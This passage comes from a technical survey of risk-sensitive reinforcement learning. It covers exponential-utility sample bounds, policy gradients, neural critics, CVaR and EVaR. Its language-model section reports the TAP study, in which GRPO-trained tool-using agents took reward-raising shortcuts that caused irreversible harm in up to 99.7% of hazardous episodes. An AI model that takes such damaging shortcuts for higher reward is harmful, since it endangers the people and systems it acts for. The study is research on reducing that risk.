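ignoring a factor of γ². The best possible rate for the expected return is SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), which Azar, Munos and Kappen established in 2013. The upper bound is therefore too large by a factor of 1/(1−γ). The lower bound, as noted earlier, is too small in the same limit.

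The best risk-neutral proofs avoid the extra factor by applying the law of total variance to the whole return instead of assuming the worst case at every step. This works because the return is a sum of rewards. Essakine and Vernade applied the same law under exponential utility with a fixed horizon, so it would be natural to reuse their proof with 1/(1−γ) in place of H.

### Why the finite-horizon proof does not carry over

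The obstacle is the power γ in the exponential Bellman equation for the recursive criterion:

Z(s) = exp(βr) × (E[Z(s′)])^γ.

Without discounting, Z is linear in the transition probabilities, so the law of total variance combines the contributions from different steps exactly. Discounting puts the average inside a nonlinear function, so the variances no longer combine this way.

The power also breaks the cancellation that limits how errors compound over an episode, in which the numerator of each ratio Z(s′)/E[Z(s′)] cancels against the next denominator. With discounting, the Bellman equation gives

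E[Z(s′)] = (exp(−βr)Z(s))^(1/γ).

The next denominator therefore contains Z(s′)^(1/γ) instead of Z(s′). Each step leaves a factor of Z(s′)^(1−1/γ), and the product has no length limit because there is no last step. Discounting shrinks the effect of distant errors, but the product no longer reduces to the exponential of a single bounded return.

Bahrami and colleagues point out two more differences. Entropic-BPI computes its certificate backwards from the last step, and a discounted problem has no last step. It also keeps separate estimates for each step of the episode, while in the discounted problem every sample for a state and action helps estimate the same probabilities. Bahrami and colleagues use the same variance bound as Essakine and Vernade, but apply it to one transition at a time and rely on the contraction to limit the total error. This makes the proof short but introduces the factor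 (1−γ)^−2.

### The RiverSwim experiment

Mortensen and Talebi tested MB-RS-QVI on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent moves along a row of states. Their version has eight states and γ = 0.95. Moving left always succeeds, and at the left end it gives a reward of 0.05. Moving right at the right end gives a reward of 1, but the current makes that end harder to reach.

They compared a risk-neutral agent with two risk-averse ones, β = −1 and β = −1.25. With 8 states and 2 actions, there are 16 state-action pairs to sample. They used 160 to 1,600 simulator calls, or 10 to 100 per pair, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each β. They computed the exact loss of each output policy from the least favourable starting state and averaged it over the runs.

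The more risk-averse agents needed more samples to reach the same average loss, and even changing the risk parameter from −1 to −1.25 made a large difference. Optimal values fall as an agent becomes more risk-averse, which lowers the largest possible loss, so a larger scale of values can't explain why these agents needed more samples.

The theorems require far more samples than the experiment used. For this problem with |β| = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the October 2026 theorem for value learning requires about 5 × 10^14 simulator calls. The policy-learning theorem, which requires about 2.4 × 10^15, is the fairer comparison because the experiment measured the loss of a policy.

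Much of this discrepancy is unrelated to risk. In the limit β = 0, the policy-learning theorem still requires about 2 billion calls, over a million times as many as the experiment used. Risk aversion multiplies that requirement by another 1.2 million. This factor accounts for a possible failure with probability about two in a billion, which would be just likely enough to matter to an agent with β = −1.

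RiverSwim is hard because the agent needs many successful moves to reach the large reward, not because any single move has such a rare outcome. If every possible transition has at least a 5% probability, for example, the relative variance of Y is at most 19, compared with 120 million in the worst case. A hundred samples per pair would then include every outcome several times.

The experiment can't confirm or refute the exponent, because the number of samples the theorem requires rises by a factor of about 95 between |β| = 1 and |β| = 1.25, while the largest data set is only ten times the smallest.

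Mortensen and Talebi could measure the loss because they knew the true transition probabilities. Someone with only the simulator's output might also have a good policy after 1,600 calls, but would have no proof, because the guarantee for MB-RS-QVI depends on a worst-case N chosen in advance. Entropic-BPI can stop earlier on easier problems, but it works only with a fixed horizon.

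## What happens when tables are replaced by policy gradients and neural networks?

The algorithms so far store a separate number for every state and action, which is impossible when a state is a camera image or a page of text. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a policy or value function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and improves the parameters in small steps. Exponential utility creates two difficulties here. The exponentials can overflow or vanish, though careful programming can mostly prevent this. The data can also lack the outcomes that matter most, which programming cannot fix.

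### Following the gradient of the entropic value

A policy gradient method changes the parameters θ in the direction that raises V fastest. Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Since ∇p = p∇log p,

∇V = (1/β) × ∇E[exp(βR)]/Z = (1/β) × E[(exp(βR)/Z) × ∇log p(τ)].

The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so ∇log p(τ) is just the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over the steps of the episode, which the agent can compute without a model. This sum averages to zero, so subtracting 1 from the weight changes nothing on average:

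∇V = E[A × sum over steps of ∇log π(a|s)], with A = (1/β)(exp(βR)/Z − 1).

The factor A, called the advantage, is positive when R is above V, for either sign of β. The update then makes the actions in that episode more likely. As β approaches 0, A becomes R − E[R], the advantage in ordinary policy gradients.

The weight exp(βR)/Z defines the tilted distribution, so a batch of n episodes is equivalent to about n/(1+χ²) episodes drawn from that distribution, where χ² is the relative variance of exp(βR). In the jackpot example with β = 1, χ² is 5,506, so a batch of 1,000 episodes is equivalent to about 0.18 episodes from the tilted distribution.

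About 96% of such batches contain no jackpot, so every return and advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. Most of the other batches contain one jackpot episode, which has 96% of the total weight and determines almost the entire update. This update is still too small, because the true weight of a jackpot is 11,013, but the 1,000 weights in a batch average 1, so none can exceed 1,000. Averaged over many batches, the update towards the jackpot is about a twelfth of what it should be.

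A common check reveals the problem only after a jackpot has turned up. It estimates the effective sample size from the batch itself, as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This estimate is 1,000, the highest possible value, for a batch without a jackpot, and drops to 1.1 when the batch contains one.

In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022) derived a gradient formula for infinite-horizon problems that also needs only observed trajectories. Standard convergence theory did not cover it, so they optimised a truncated and smoothed version of the cost and gave conditions under which a sequence of truncations solves the original problem. Their algorithm looks for a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but the policy there may not be the best one.

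### The logarithm of a single sample

An agent can also learn values one transition at a time, as Q-learning does, instead of weighting whole episodes. The obvious update moves Q(s,a) towards r + (1/β) log exp(βV(s′)), where s′ is the next state the agent observed, but the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving the ordinary risk-neutral target r + V(s′). In the two-day example, travelling leads to a site worth 5 or a site worth 1, so the single-sample targets average 3, while the entropic value at β = −1 is 1.67. This gap is the small-sample bias described earlier, which is largest when each estimate uses only one sample.

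One remedy is to update exponential values and take the logarithm only at the end. Vivek Borkar did this in a 2002 Q-learning algorithm for the long-run value per step. In the same year, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier avoided exponentials by rescaling the temporal difference, the gap between the observed target and the current estimate that Q-learning uses to correct a value. They multiplied positive differences by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, for some κ between −1 and 1. With κ = 0.5, travelling would be worth 2. These multipliers never exceed 2, so no single sample can dominate, but the agent optimises a different risk criterion.

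### Q-learning for a discounted surrogate

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) presents two Q-learning methods for risk-averse agents with discounting. The static criterion would need a separate value function for every risk parameter βγ^t, so the methods optimise a surrogate, the recursive criterion described earlier, which Evan Porteus studied in 1975.

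Their simpler method stores x(s,a) = exp(βQ(s,a)/γ) and after each transition updates

x(s,a) ← x(s,a) + α × [exp(βr/γ) × (min over a′ of x(s′,a′))^γ − x(s,a)],

where α is the step size. The average over next states is outside every nonlinear function, so one sample gives an unbiased target. The second method stores Q and also a table of averages of exponentials. It updates the averages on a faster schedule and moves Q towards their logarithms. Thoppe and colleagues proved that both methods converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps visiting every state and action and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates.

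In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, always taking the risky action is worth 0.92 to a risk-neutral agent, so it takes the risk. At β = −0.1, the recursive value of the risky action is −47.6. Even this small β has a large effect because the bad state is worth −100, which makes the product of |β| and the range of values 10.

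A risk-averse agent's recursive value is a lower bound on its static value, but the two criteria can favour different policies. Thoppe and colleagues also bounded the gap between them. If rewards are never negative and every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, the optimal exponential values for the recursive criterion at β and the static one at β/γ differ by at most K(1−γ), where K bounds the expected time to absorption. The bound can be loose. With K = 10 and γ = 0.99, it allows the exponential values to differ by 0.1, so for β near −1, a static value of 5 is compatible with a recursive value of only about 2.2.

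Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the errors of both methods shrink as 1/√n after n updates, up to logarithms. The constants, however, are exponential. For the simpler method, the bound on the relative error of x contains the ratio of the largest to the smallest value that x can take, which is at least

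exp(2|β|R_max/(γ(1−γ))),

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The number of updates depends on the square of this ratio, so it grows at least as exp(4|β|R_max/(γ(1−γ))). With |β| = 1, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is about 2 × 10^19, whereas the exponential factor in the best bound for a simulator is 22,000. Other constants make the bound larger still. The proof replaces γ by a weaker contraction factor, which in this example is within two billionths of 1. For the second method, the exponent also contains a step-size constant that must exceed 1/(1−γ).

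These constants come from a worst-case proof, and the methods can learn much faster on easy problems. Naskar and colleagues tested both on a grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 30 for falling off a cliff. After 500 episodes, risk-neutral Q-learning favored the short route beside the cliff, while both methods with β = −10 kept farther away. Here |β| times the cliff penalty is 300, but the outcomes that dominate the objective are not rare, because the agent slips 2% of the time beside the cliff and 80% of the time in the middle row.

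### A neural network that works with logarithms

Numerical problems long kept neural methods close to risk-neutral. *RAPTOR* (2021), which trains planners by backpropagation, could use the exact entropic value in its experiments only with β = −0.001 or −0.0001, and used the mean-variance approximation for stronger risk aversion. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) rewrites its training target with the log-sum-exp trick to avoid such problems.

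*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) shows what goes wrong in an actor-critic method, where one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. If the critic outputs Z directly, training minimises the squared difference between Z(s,a) and exp(βr)Z(s′). The paper tests this on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, with β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The values and gradients were almost zero for negative β, and orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary method for positive β. Only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy.

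Their remedy is to let the critic output the logarithm of Z. If x is its output and y is the logarithm of the target, the gradient of the squared error contains the factor

e^x(e^x − e^y) = e^(x + max(x,y)) × f(x,y),

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the first exponential can overflow. The method subtracts a constant from its exponent, which rescales the gradients of the whole batch, and clips extreme values. With these changes, the agent learned an optimal policy at all four values of β.

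The actor also avoids exponential weights. Granados and Pacheco proved that for a policy that doesn't randomise, the gradient of the entropic value is an average of ordinary gradients of Q, taken over states drawn from the tilted distribution. Their algorithm instead uses states from past experience and drops a term that is hard to estimate. They proved that small steps in this approximate direction still improve the policy, but only for policies stored as a table.

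Their theory concerns undiscounted returns, but the practical algorithm multiplies the next value by γ in its target. This is the same kind of target as in the simpler method of Thoppe and colleagues, so the network learns a recursive value.

In the first robotics test, an agent balances an inverted pendulum, and standard normal noise affects the reward whenever the pendulum is on one side of the track. Each noisy step is worth 0.5 less to the agent at β = −1 and 0.5 more at β = 1. Agents trained with the new method avoided the noisy region at β = −1 and sought it out at β = 1, with high returns in both cases. An earlier exponential actor-critic, R-AC, learned poor policies. The new method also beat R-AC on noisy versions of three simulated robots (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant). Its final performance was similar to a leading mean-variance method's on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and better on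 Ant.

The pendulum task suits this approach well. Over ten noisy steps, exp(βR) has a relative variance of e^10 − 1, or about 22,000, which makes weighting whole episodes impractical. Over one step, the relative variance is only 1.7. If a critic learns each step accurately, the errors from the ten steps can add instead of multiplying. Such a critic doesn't help with a rare jackpot, where all the difficulty is in one transition.

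Granados and Pacheco warn that their method may still be numerically unstable in some settings, and that users must tune β for each task.

### Guarantees beyond tables

Theory for function approximation starts from the fact that Z, unlike V, is linear in the transition probabilities. If these probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, then the average of Z(s′) is also linear in those features, and an agent can estimate it by linear regression.

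Yingjie Fei, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang used this structure in 2021 to prove regret bounds for finite-horizon problems, and also covered more general function classes. One difficulty was that regularisation biases regression estimates towards zero where data are scarce. A future return of zero corresponds to Z = 1, so the agent should subtract 1 from Z before the regression.

Function approximation can reduce the dependence on the number of states and actions, but it can't remove the exponential factor in general. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so the earlier lower bounds still apply. For discounted problems, Naskar and colleagues leave function approximation to future work, and the method of Granados and Pacheco has no convergence guarantee with neural networks.

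### Training language models

The entropic policy gradient is now commonly applied to language models. A popular training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* replaces this comparison with the entropic advantage, estimating Z from the same group.

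The change shifts training towards hard prompts. Suppose one prompt has 1 correct answer out of 16 and another has 15, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Measured by the sum of absolute advantages, both prompts have the same influence under an ordinary average. With β = 2, the hard prompt has five times as much influence as the easy one.

The researchers tried β = 2, 4 and 8, and rewards were mostly 0 or 1, so the product of β and the reward range was between 2 and 8. At β = 2, a group of 16 answers gives at least 6.7 effective samples. At β = 8, the worst case is 0.02 effective samples, for a prompt the model solves about once in 3,000 attempts. The method skips groups whose answers are all wrong or all right, so it would almost never learn from such a prompt.

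For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt was 28.6%, up from 26.6% with GRPO, and the chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts was 48.3%, up from 45.3%. The training reward grew more slowly with larger values of β, and the researchers recommend β = 2.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use positive β for a different purpose. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model on one scientific or engineering problem, where only the best solution counts. They found that a large β made early training unstable, while a small one gave almost no signal later, when improvements became tiny, so the method chooses β separately for each group of 64 attempts. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives the rule: choose β so that the KL divergence between the group's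 weights and equal weights is log 2.

This rule limits how far a few samples can dominate. If the rewards are roughly normal, it sets β to about 1.2 divided by their standard deviation, and the 64 attempts have an effective sample size of about 16. A single outstanding solution can get at most 31% of the weight. In a test on writing fast code for a graphics processor, the best program took 1,203 microseconds with the adaptive β, 1,484 with β fixed at 2, and 1,986 when training maximised the expected reward. The best human entry took 1,371. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reuses the objective for a smaller model, with groups of 16.

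Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) study risk-averse training in *TAP*, using agents that handle harmless requests with software tools, where a shortcut usually works but occasionally causes irreversible damage. They point out that the weights in a group depend on β times the spread of its rewards, so a fixed β has less effect as training makes the attempts more alike and the spread shrinks. They therefore divide the rewards in each group by their standard deviation and use β = −2 throughout.

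This keeps the agent cautious, but it no longer maximises exponential utility with one fixed β. In a group of eight attempts with one failure and seven equal successes, the failure gets 98% of the weight, whether the loss was small or large. The table shows how often two of the three models caused harm in episodes with a hidden hazard.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
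| Qwen3-8B | SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

GRPO made the agents more dangerous in every case because the shortcut has the higher average reward. TAP reduced harm below the starting level, though most hazardous episodes on SafeTask still ended badly. In SafeTask's safe episodes, TAP's completion rate was within about five percentage points of GRPO's.

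Dong and colleagues also made the hazards more common during training. The agents met them in 40% of training episodes, compared with roughly 10% at deployment, and the researchers reweighted the episodes to correct for the difference. They could do this because they had built the hazards into the tasks and knew how often each should occur.

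## Can the exponential cost be avoided?

The lower bounds rule out an algorithm that needs few samples on every problem, but they are worst-case bounds for the entropic value at a fixed β. Far fewer samples can be enough if the problem is easier, or if a smaller β or a different risk measure is acceptable.

### Choosing a smaller β

If a policy's returns lie between 0 and G, estimating its entropic value to within ε takes up to sinh²(x/2)/(βε)² episodes, where x = |β|G. Estimating its mean to the same accuracy takes up to G²/(4ε²) episodes. The table lists the ratio of these two bounds, sinh²(x/2)/(x²/4), as the "relative cost".

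In return for needing more samples, the agent gives more weight to rare failures, as the table also shows. Suppose a policy nearly always earns G but earns 0 with a tiny probability p. The chance of failure lowers the expected return by pG, but it lowers a risk-averse agent's value by about p(exp(x) − 1)/|β|, which is (exp(x) − 1)/x times as much.

| \|β\|G | Relative cost | Extra weight on a very rare total loss | Largest difference between V and the mean |
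|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.7 | 12% of G |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 29 | 48% |
| 10 | 220 | 2,200 | 67% |
| 20 | 1.2 million | 24 million | 80% |

When |β|G is at most about 2, risk sensitivity requires almost no extra samples, but it also offers little protection. An agent with |β|G = 1 treats a rare disaster as only 1.7 times as bad as a risk-neutral agent does.

If |β| shrinks as 1/H, |β|G never exceeds 1 and the exponential cost disappears for episodes of any length. How much risk sensitivity the agent loses depends on whether its risks are independent. Suppose an episode consists of 100 fair coin tosses, each worth 1 or 0. The total has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The agent values it at 38.0 when β = −1 and at 49.9 when β = −0.01. With |β| = 1/H, the deduction for risk stays at about an eighth of a reward unit even as more tosses increase the standard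 deviation, so the agent is practically risk-neutral when risks are independent.

If a single coin toss decides whether the whole episode gives a total reward of H or 0, the deduction is 12% of H at every episode length. The agent therefore stays mildly averse to risks that affect the whole episode at once.

Shrinking |β| as 1/√H is a compromise between these extremes. For independent risks, the deduction then grows in proportion to the standard deviation. But |β|G can grow as √H, so the worst-case number of samples is still exponential in √H.

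Lowering β is therefore a real compromise if β reflects someone's actual attitude to money or harm. It matters much less if β is only a tuning parameter, as in most of the language-model work.

### Easier problems

The worst case requires a rare outcome that dominates the exponential average, and coin tosses have no such outcome. For the 100 tosses at β = −0.1, |β|G is 10, so the relative variance could be as high as 5,506, but it is actually 0.28.

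At β = −1 the relative variance is about 250 million, so estimating V to within 0.1 from whole returns would take 25 billion episodes. As in the noisy pendulum task, an agent that estimates each step separately needs far fewer. One toss has a relative variance of only 0.21, so about 2,100 episodes are enough for all 100 tosses.

With a simulator, the exponential factor also disappears if every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, because the relative variance of one transition is then at most 1/p_min − 1, as in the RiverSwim example. An agent that plays whole episodes may still need exponentially many samples, because reaching an important state can take many moderately unlikely moves. For example, if reaching a state takes ten moves in a row and each succeeds with probability 1/3, the agent reaches it on average once in 59,049 episodes.

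Problems are also easier when the best action is clearly better than the others. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the gap of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), and a policy's loss is the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it takes. If every wrong action has a gap of at least some positive minimum, an agent can eventually stop trying wrong actions, and its regret grows as log K instead of √K.

Fei and Xu (2022), in *Cascaded Gaps*, extended this idea to exponential utility. Losses add up only on the exponential scale, where earlier rewards multiply everything that follows, so for positive β they defined the gap as

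(1/β) × exp(β × rewards so far) × [exp(βV*(s)) − exp(βQ*(s,a))].

For negative β they included a further factor of exp(|β|H), which keeps the gaps for the two signs at a similar size. Let Δ_min be the smallest nonzero gap over all states, actions and histories. They proved that the regret of RSQ2, the Q-learning method from 2021, is at most of order

((exp(|β|H) − 1)/β)² × H⁴SA log(HSAK/δ)/Δ_min.

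The bound for RSVI2 grows only with log K, but it contains the square of the same exponential factor. A large gap Δ_min can cancel one of the two factors, since Δ_min can be as large as (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|. For positive β, however, a gap of that size requires high rewards along every possible history, which excludes the hard problems.

Suppose instead that the agent chooses between two slot machines with a prize of 10. At β = 1, one has an entropic value of log 2 and the other's is 0.1 lower, so the gap between the exponentials of these values is about 0.19. If we ignore logarithms and powers of H, S and A, the new bound improves on the old √K bound only after about 13 billion episodes.

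Fei and Xu also proved a lower bound on regret of order (exp(|β|(H−1)) − 1)/(β²Δ_min) for problems with small gaps, if |β|(H−1) is at least log 4. Gaps change how regret grows with K, but they don't remove the exponential factor. When risk sensitivity is mild, with |β| at most 1/H, their upper bound is polynomial in H, apart from its dependence on Δ_min.

Learning from a fixed dataset doesn't remove the exponential growth either. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* gives upper and lower bounds on the required dataset size. Both contain 4 sinh²(x/2), which grows exponentially in x = |β|/(1−γ). Both also grow with a coefficient that measures how poorly the dataset covers the states and actions of the optimal policy.

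### Conditional value at risk

A popular alternative is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction τ of episodes. One can write it as

CVaR_τ(R) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)]/τ }.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ equals the mean return when τ = 1 and approaches the smallest possible return as τ approaches 0. It never gives an episode more than 1/τ times its ordinary weight. Under exponential utility, the limit on an episode's relative weight can be as high as exp(|β|G).

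*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves that if returns lie between 0 and 1, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(SAK/τ) on some problem. The argument again compares two slot machines, which here pay 1 with probabilities 1 − τ and 1 − τ + Δ. Their CVaRs differ by Δ/τ, and their KL divergence is about Δ²/τ. Distinguishing CVaRs that differ by ε therefore takes about 1/(τε²) plays. At τ = 0.05, that is 20 times as many as it takes to distinguish means that differ by ε, but the number doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon.

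Optimising CVaR requires a larger state, because the agent has to keep track of past rewards. Wang and colleagues give the agent a budget b at the start of the episode, subtract each reward from it, and include the remaining budget in the state. The agent minimises the expected shortfall E[max(b − R, 0)], where R is the total reward, and chooses the starting budget that gives the highest CVaR.

The budget doesn't increase exploration, because the agent is assumed to know the reward distributions and can work out how the budget changes. It does increase computation. With a grid of budgets spaced 1/√K apart, the running time is of order S²AHK². For S = 10 states, A = 2 actions, H = 10 steps and K = 1 million episodes, that is about 2 × 10^15 operations.

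The original analysis of CVaR-UCBVI gave a regret bound of order √(SAK)/τ in general. It improved 1/τ to 1/√τ, the best possible rate, only when the returns had a density bounded away from zero, which rules out any problem with finitely many possible returns. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed this condition without changing the algorithm.

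The proof uses the fact that a budget of 0 always gives an estimated CVaR of 0. The budget the agent chooses must do at least as well, so its estimated expected shortfall is at most τ. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is no larger than its mean and is therefore also at most about τ. Other terms still contain 1/τ and become negligible only when K is above roughly S²A²H⁴/τ² and S³AH²/τ. With S = H = 10, A = 2 and τ = 0.05, this takes about 1.6 billion episodes.

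CVaR takes fewer episodes to estimate than the entropic value, largely because it gives very little weight to very rare events. Consider the policy that earns 10 except when it fails completely, which happens with probability 4.5 in 100,000. An agent with β = −1 values it at 9.31, but its CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 9.99. Lowering the CVaR to 9.31 would require a τ of about 0.00066, and estimating it to within 0.1 would then take about a million episodes, compared with 550,000 for the entropic value. A CVaR agent therefore needs less data only if someone has decided in advance that such failures are too rare to matter.

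### CVaR at every step

Applying CVaR at every step, like the recursive entropic criterion, avoids the enlarged state:

Q(s,a) = r + γ × CVaR_τ(V(s′)).

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that about

SA/((1−γ)⁴τ²ε²)

simulator calls are enough to learn a good policy, and that every algorithm needs about (1−γτ)SA/((1−γ)⁴τε²). The table compares their upper bound with the best one for the recursive entropic criterion, which is due to Bahrami and colleagues. Both are for learning a policy with 10 states. The entries are multiples of SA/ε², without constants and logarithms.

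| γ | Entropic, \|β\| = 1 | CVaR at every step, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^6 |
| 0.95 | 2 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^7 |
| 0.99 | 3 × 10^48 | 4 × 10^10 |

The two are of similar size for an effective horizon of 10, but not for longer ones.

This advantage depends on having a simulator. For agents that play whole episodes, Deng and colleagues list an earlier lower bound by Du, Wang and Huang that contains the factor 1/τ^(H−1). With τ = 0.05 and H = 10, this factor is about 5 × 10^11, far more than exp(10) ≈ 22,000. Taking the worst 5% at each step means taking the worst 5% of the worst 5% over successive steps, so the value can depend on a state that the agent reaches with probability τ^(H−1). A simulator can start from that state directly, while an exploring agent has to reach it by playing episodes.

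Deng and colleagues also studied an agent that maximises the smallest possible return, which is the limit of both criteria under extreme risk aversion. With a simulator, this agent needs about SA/p_min calls, where p_min is the smallest probability of any possible transition. The number of calls does not depend on the accuracy ε because the agent only has to see every possible next state once. This agrees with the earlier calculation for exponential utility, in which learning with a large |β| takes a manageable number of samples if no transition is rare.

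### A family of risk measures

In their 2026 paper on optimised certainty equivalents, Mortensen and Talebi compared several such measures with a single theorem. An optimised certainty equivalent has the form

max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] },

where u is a concave utility function with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. One can read η as an amount that the agent counts as certain, with u judging whatever is left over or missing. Choosing u(t) = (exp(βt) − 1)/β with negative β gives the entropic value. CVaR has u(t) = t/τ for losses and 0 for gains.

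When the agent applies the measure at every step, their bound on the number of simulator calls is proportional to the square of u(−1/(1−γ)), the utility of the largest possible shortfall. For an effective horizon of 10, this utility has the following sizes.

| Measure | Size of u(−10) | How the bound for learning a policy grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | 60 | (1−γ)^−8 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.05 | 200 | (1−γ)^−6 τ^−2 |
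| Entropic, β = −1 | 22,025 | exp(2\|β\|/(1−γ)), times powers of 1/(1−γ) |
| Smallest possible return | infinite | no finite bound |

The general proof gives loose bounds. It doubles the exponent for the entropic value, and its bound for CVaR has two more factors of 1/(1−γ) than Deng and colleagues need. But it shows why the entropic value requires so many more samples. Its utility falls exponentially as the loss grows, while the utility falls linearly for CVaR and quadratically for mean-variance.

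Mortensen and Talebi also proved that, except for utilities that reduce to the ordinary mean, a finite worst-case guarantee exists only if u is finite for every loss. Otherwise, an outcome with arbitrarily small probability can change the value by a fixed amount, and no number of samples can rule out that outcome. In Deng and colleagues' analysis, the smallest possible return can be learned only because their bound depends on p_min.

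For CVaR, Mortensen and Talebi state a lower bound that grows as 1/τ², which would match the upper bound's dependence on τ. This lower bound looks too large when τ is small, because their hard problem has only one random transition, with two outcomes, and the plain sample estimate for such a problem needs a number of samples proportional to 1/τ.

### Using many values of β to reach another goal

Another option is to keep exponential utility for computation but not as the final goal. Chernoff's inequality turns an entropic value into a return that the agent will exceed with probability at least 1 − α. Choosing the β that gives the highest such return defines the entropic value at risk:

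EVaR_α(R) = sup over β < 0 of { V_β(R) − log(1/α)/|β| }.

As *RASR* notes, EVaR is never above the CVaR at the same level, which is never above the α-quantile. For the 100 coin tosses and α = 0.05, EVaR is 37.8, CVaR is 39.7 and the quantile is 42. With EVaR, the user chooses a probability α instead of β, and *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* gives this as another reason to prefer EVaR.

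To maximise EVaR, an agent needs an optimal entropic policy for each of many values of β. Marthe and colleagues showed that only finitely many policies are ever optimal, which reduces the work. As β changes, the optimal policy stays the same over whole intervals, then typically switches one action in one state at one step. They call the full set of these policies the optimality front. At a given β, their algorithm, DOLFIN, measures how much worse the other actions are, uses this to calculate how far β can move before the policy might change, and skips the values in between. In their tests, this took up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a regular grid.

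Once the front is known, the planner can score each of its policies directly on the actual goal. Marthe and colleagues tried this on a problem in which a shop decides how much stock to order over ten periods. The front contained 20 policies. The table gives the chance of earning at most a quarter of the best possible mean, and the CVaR at 5%.

| Policy | Chance of a very low return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
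| Highest mean | 1.1 in 10,000 | 31.45 |
| Risk measure applied at every step | 15 in 10,000 | 30.00 |
| Best policy in the front | 0.13 in 10,000 | 32.54 |

A policy that also tracks past earnings can reduce the chance of a very low return by another factor of 20. No policy in the front can do this, because each one depends only on the current state and the time.

### Whether learning inherits the cost

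Marthe and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known and leave learning to future work. An agent that has to estimate them can use the same data for every β, so considering many values requires little extra data. The β furthest from zero determines how much data the agent needs, so a guarantee for the whole front still requires the exponential number of samples needed for that β.

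EVaR can need even more samples, because its definition optimizes over β instead of fixing it. A policy that always earns 10 has an EVaR of 10. If it fails completely with a probability of about 4 in 10^15, its EVaR at α = 0.05 drops to 9, because the optimal β is then about −3.1. No realistic amount of data could reveal such a failure, and CVaR at the same level would hardly change. In general, ignoring all β with |β| above log(1/α)/ε lowers EVaR by at most ε. The number of samples needed to learn EVaR to within ε can therefore be exponential in G log(1/α)/ε, the value of |β|G at that limit.

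A learner whose real goal is CVaR or the chance of a low return doesn't need accurate entropic values. It can estimate a model, compute the front as if the model were exact, and test each policy on the front in new episodes. Estimating the chance of a low return with a standard error of one percentage point takes at most about 2,500 episodes per policy, or 50,000 for a front of 20 policies, regardless of β.

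These tests can identify a good policy among the candidates, but they can't show that it is close to the best one overall. If the data don't include a rare disaster, the policy that avoids it may never become a candidate, and a few thousand test episodes will probably miss the disaster too.
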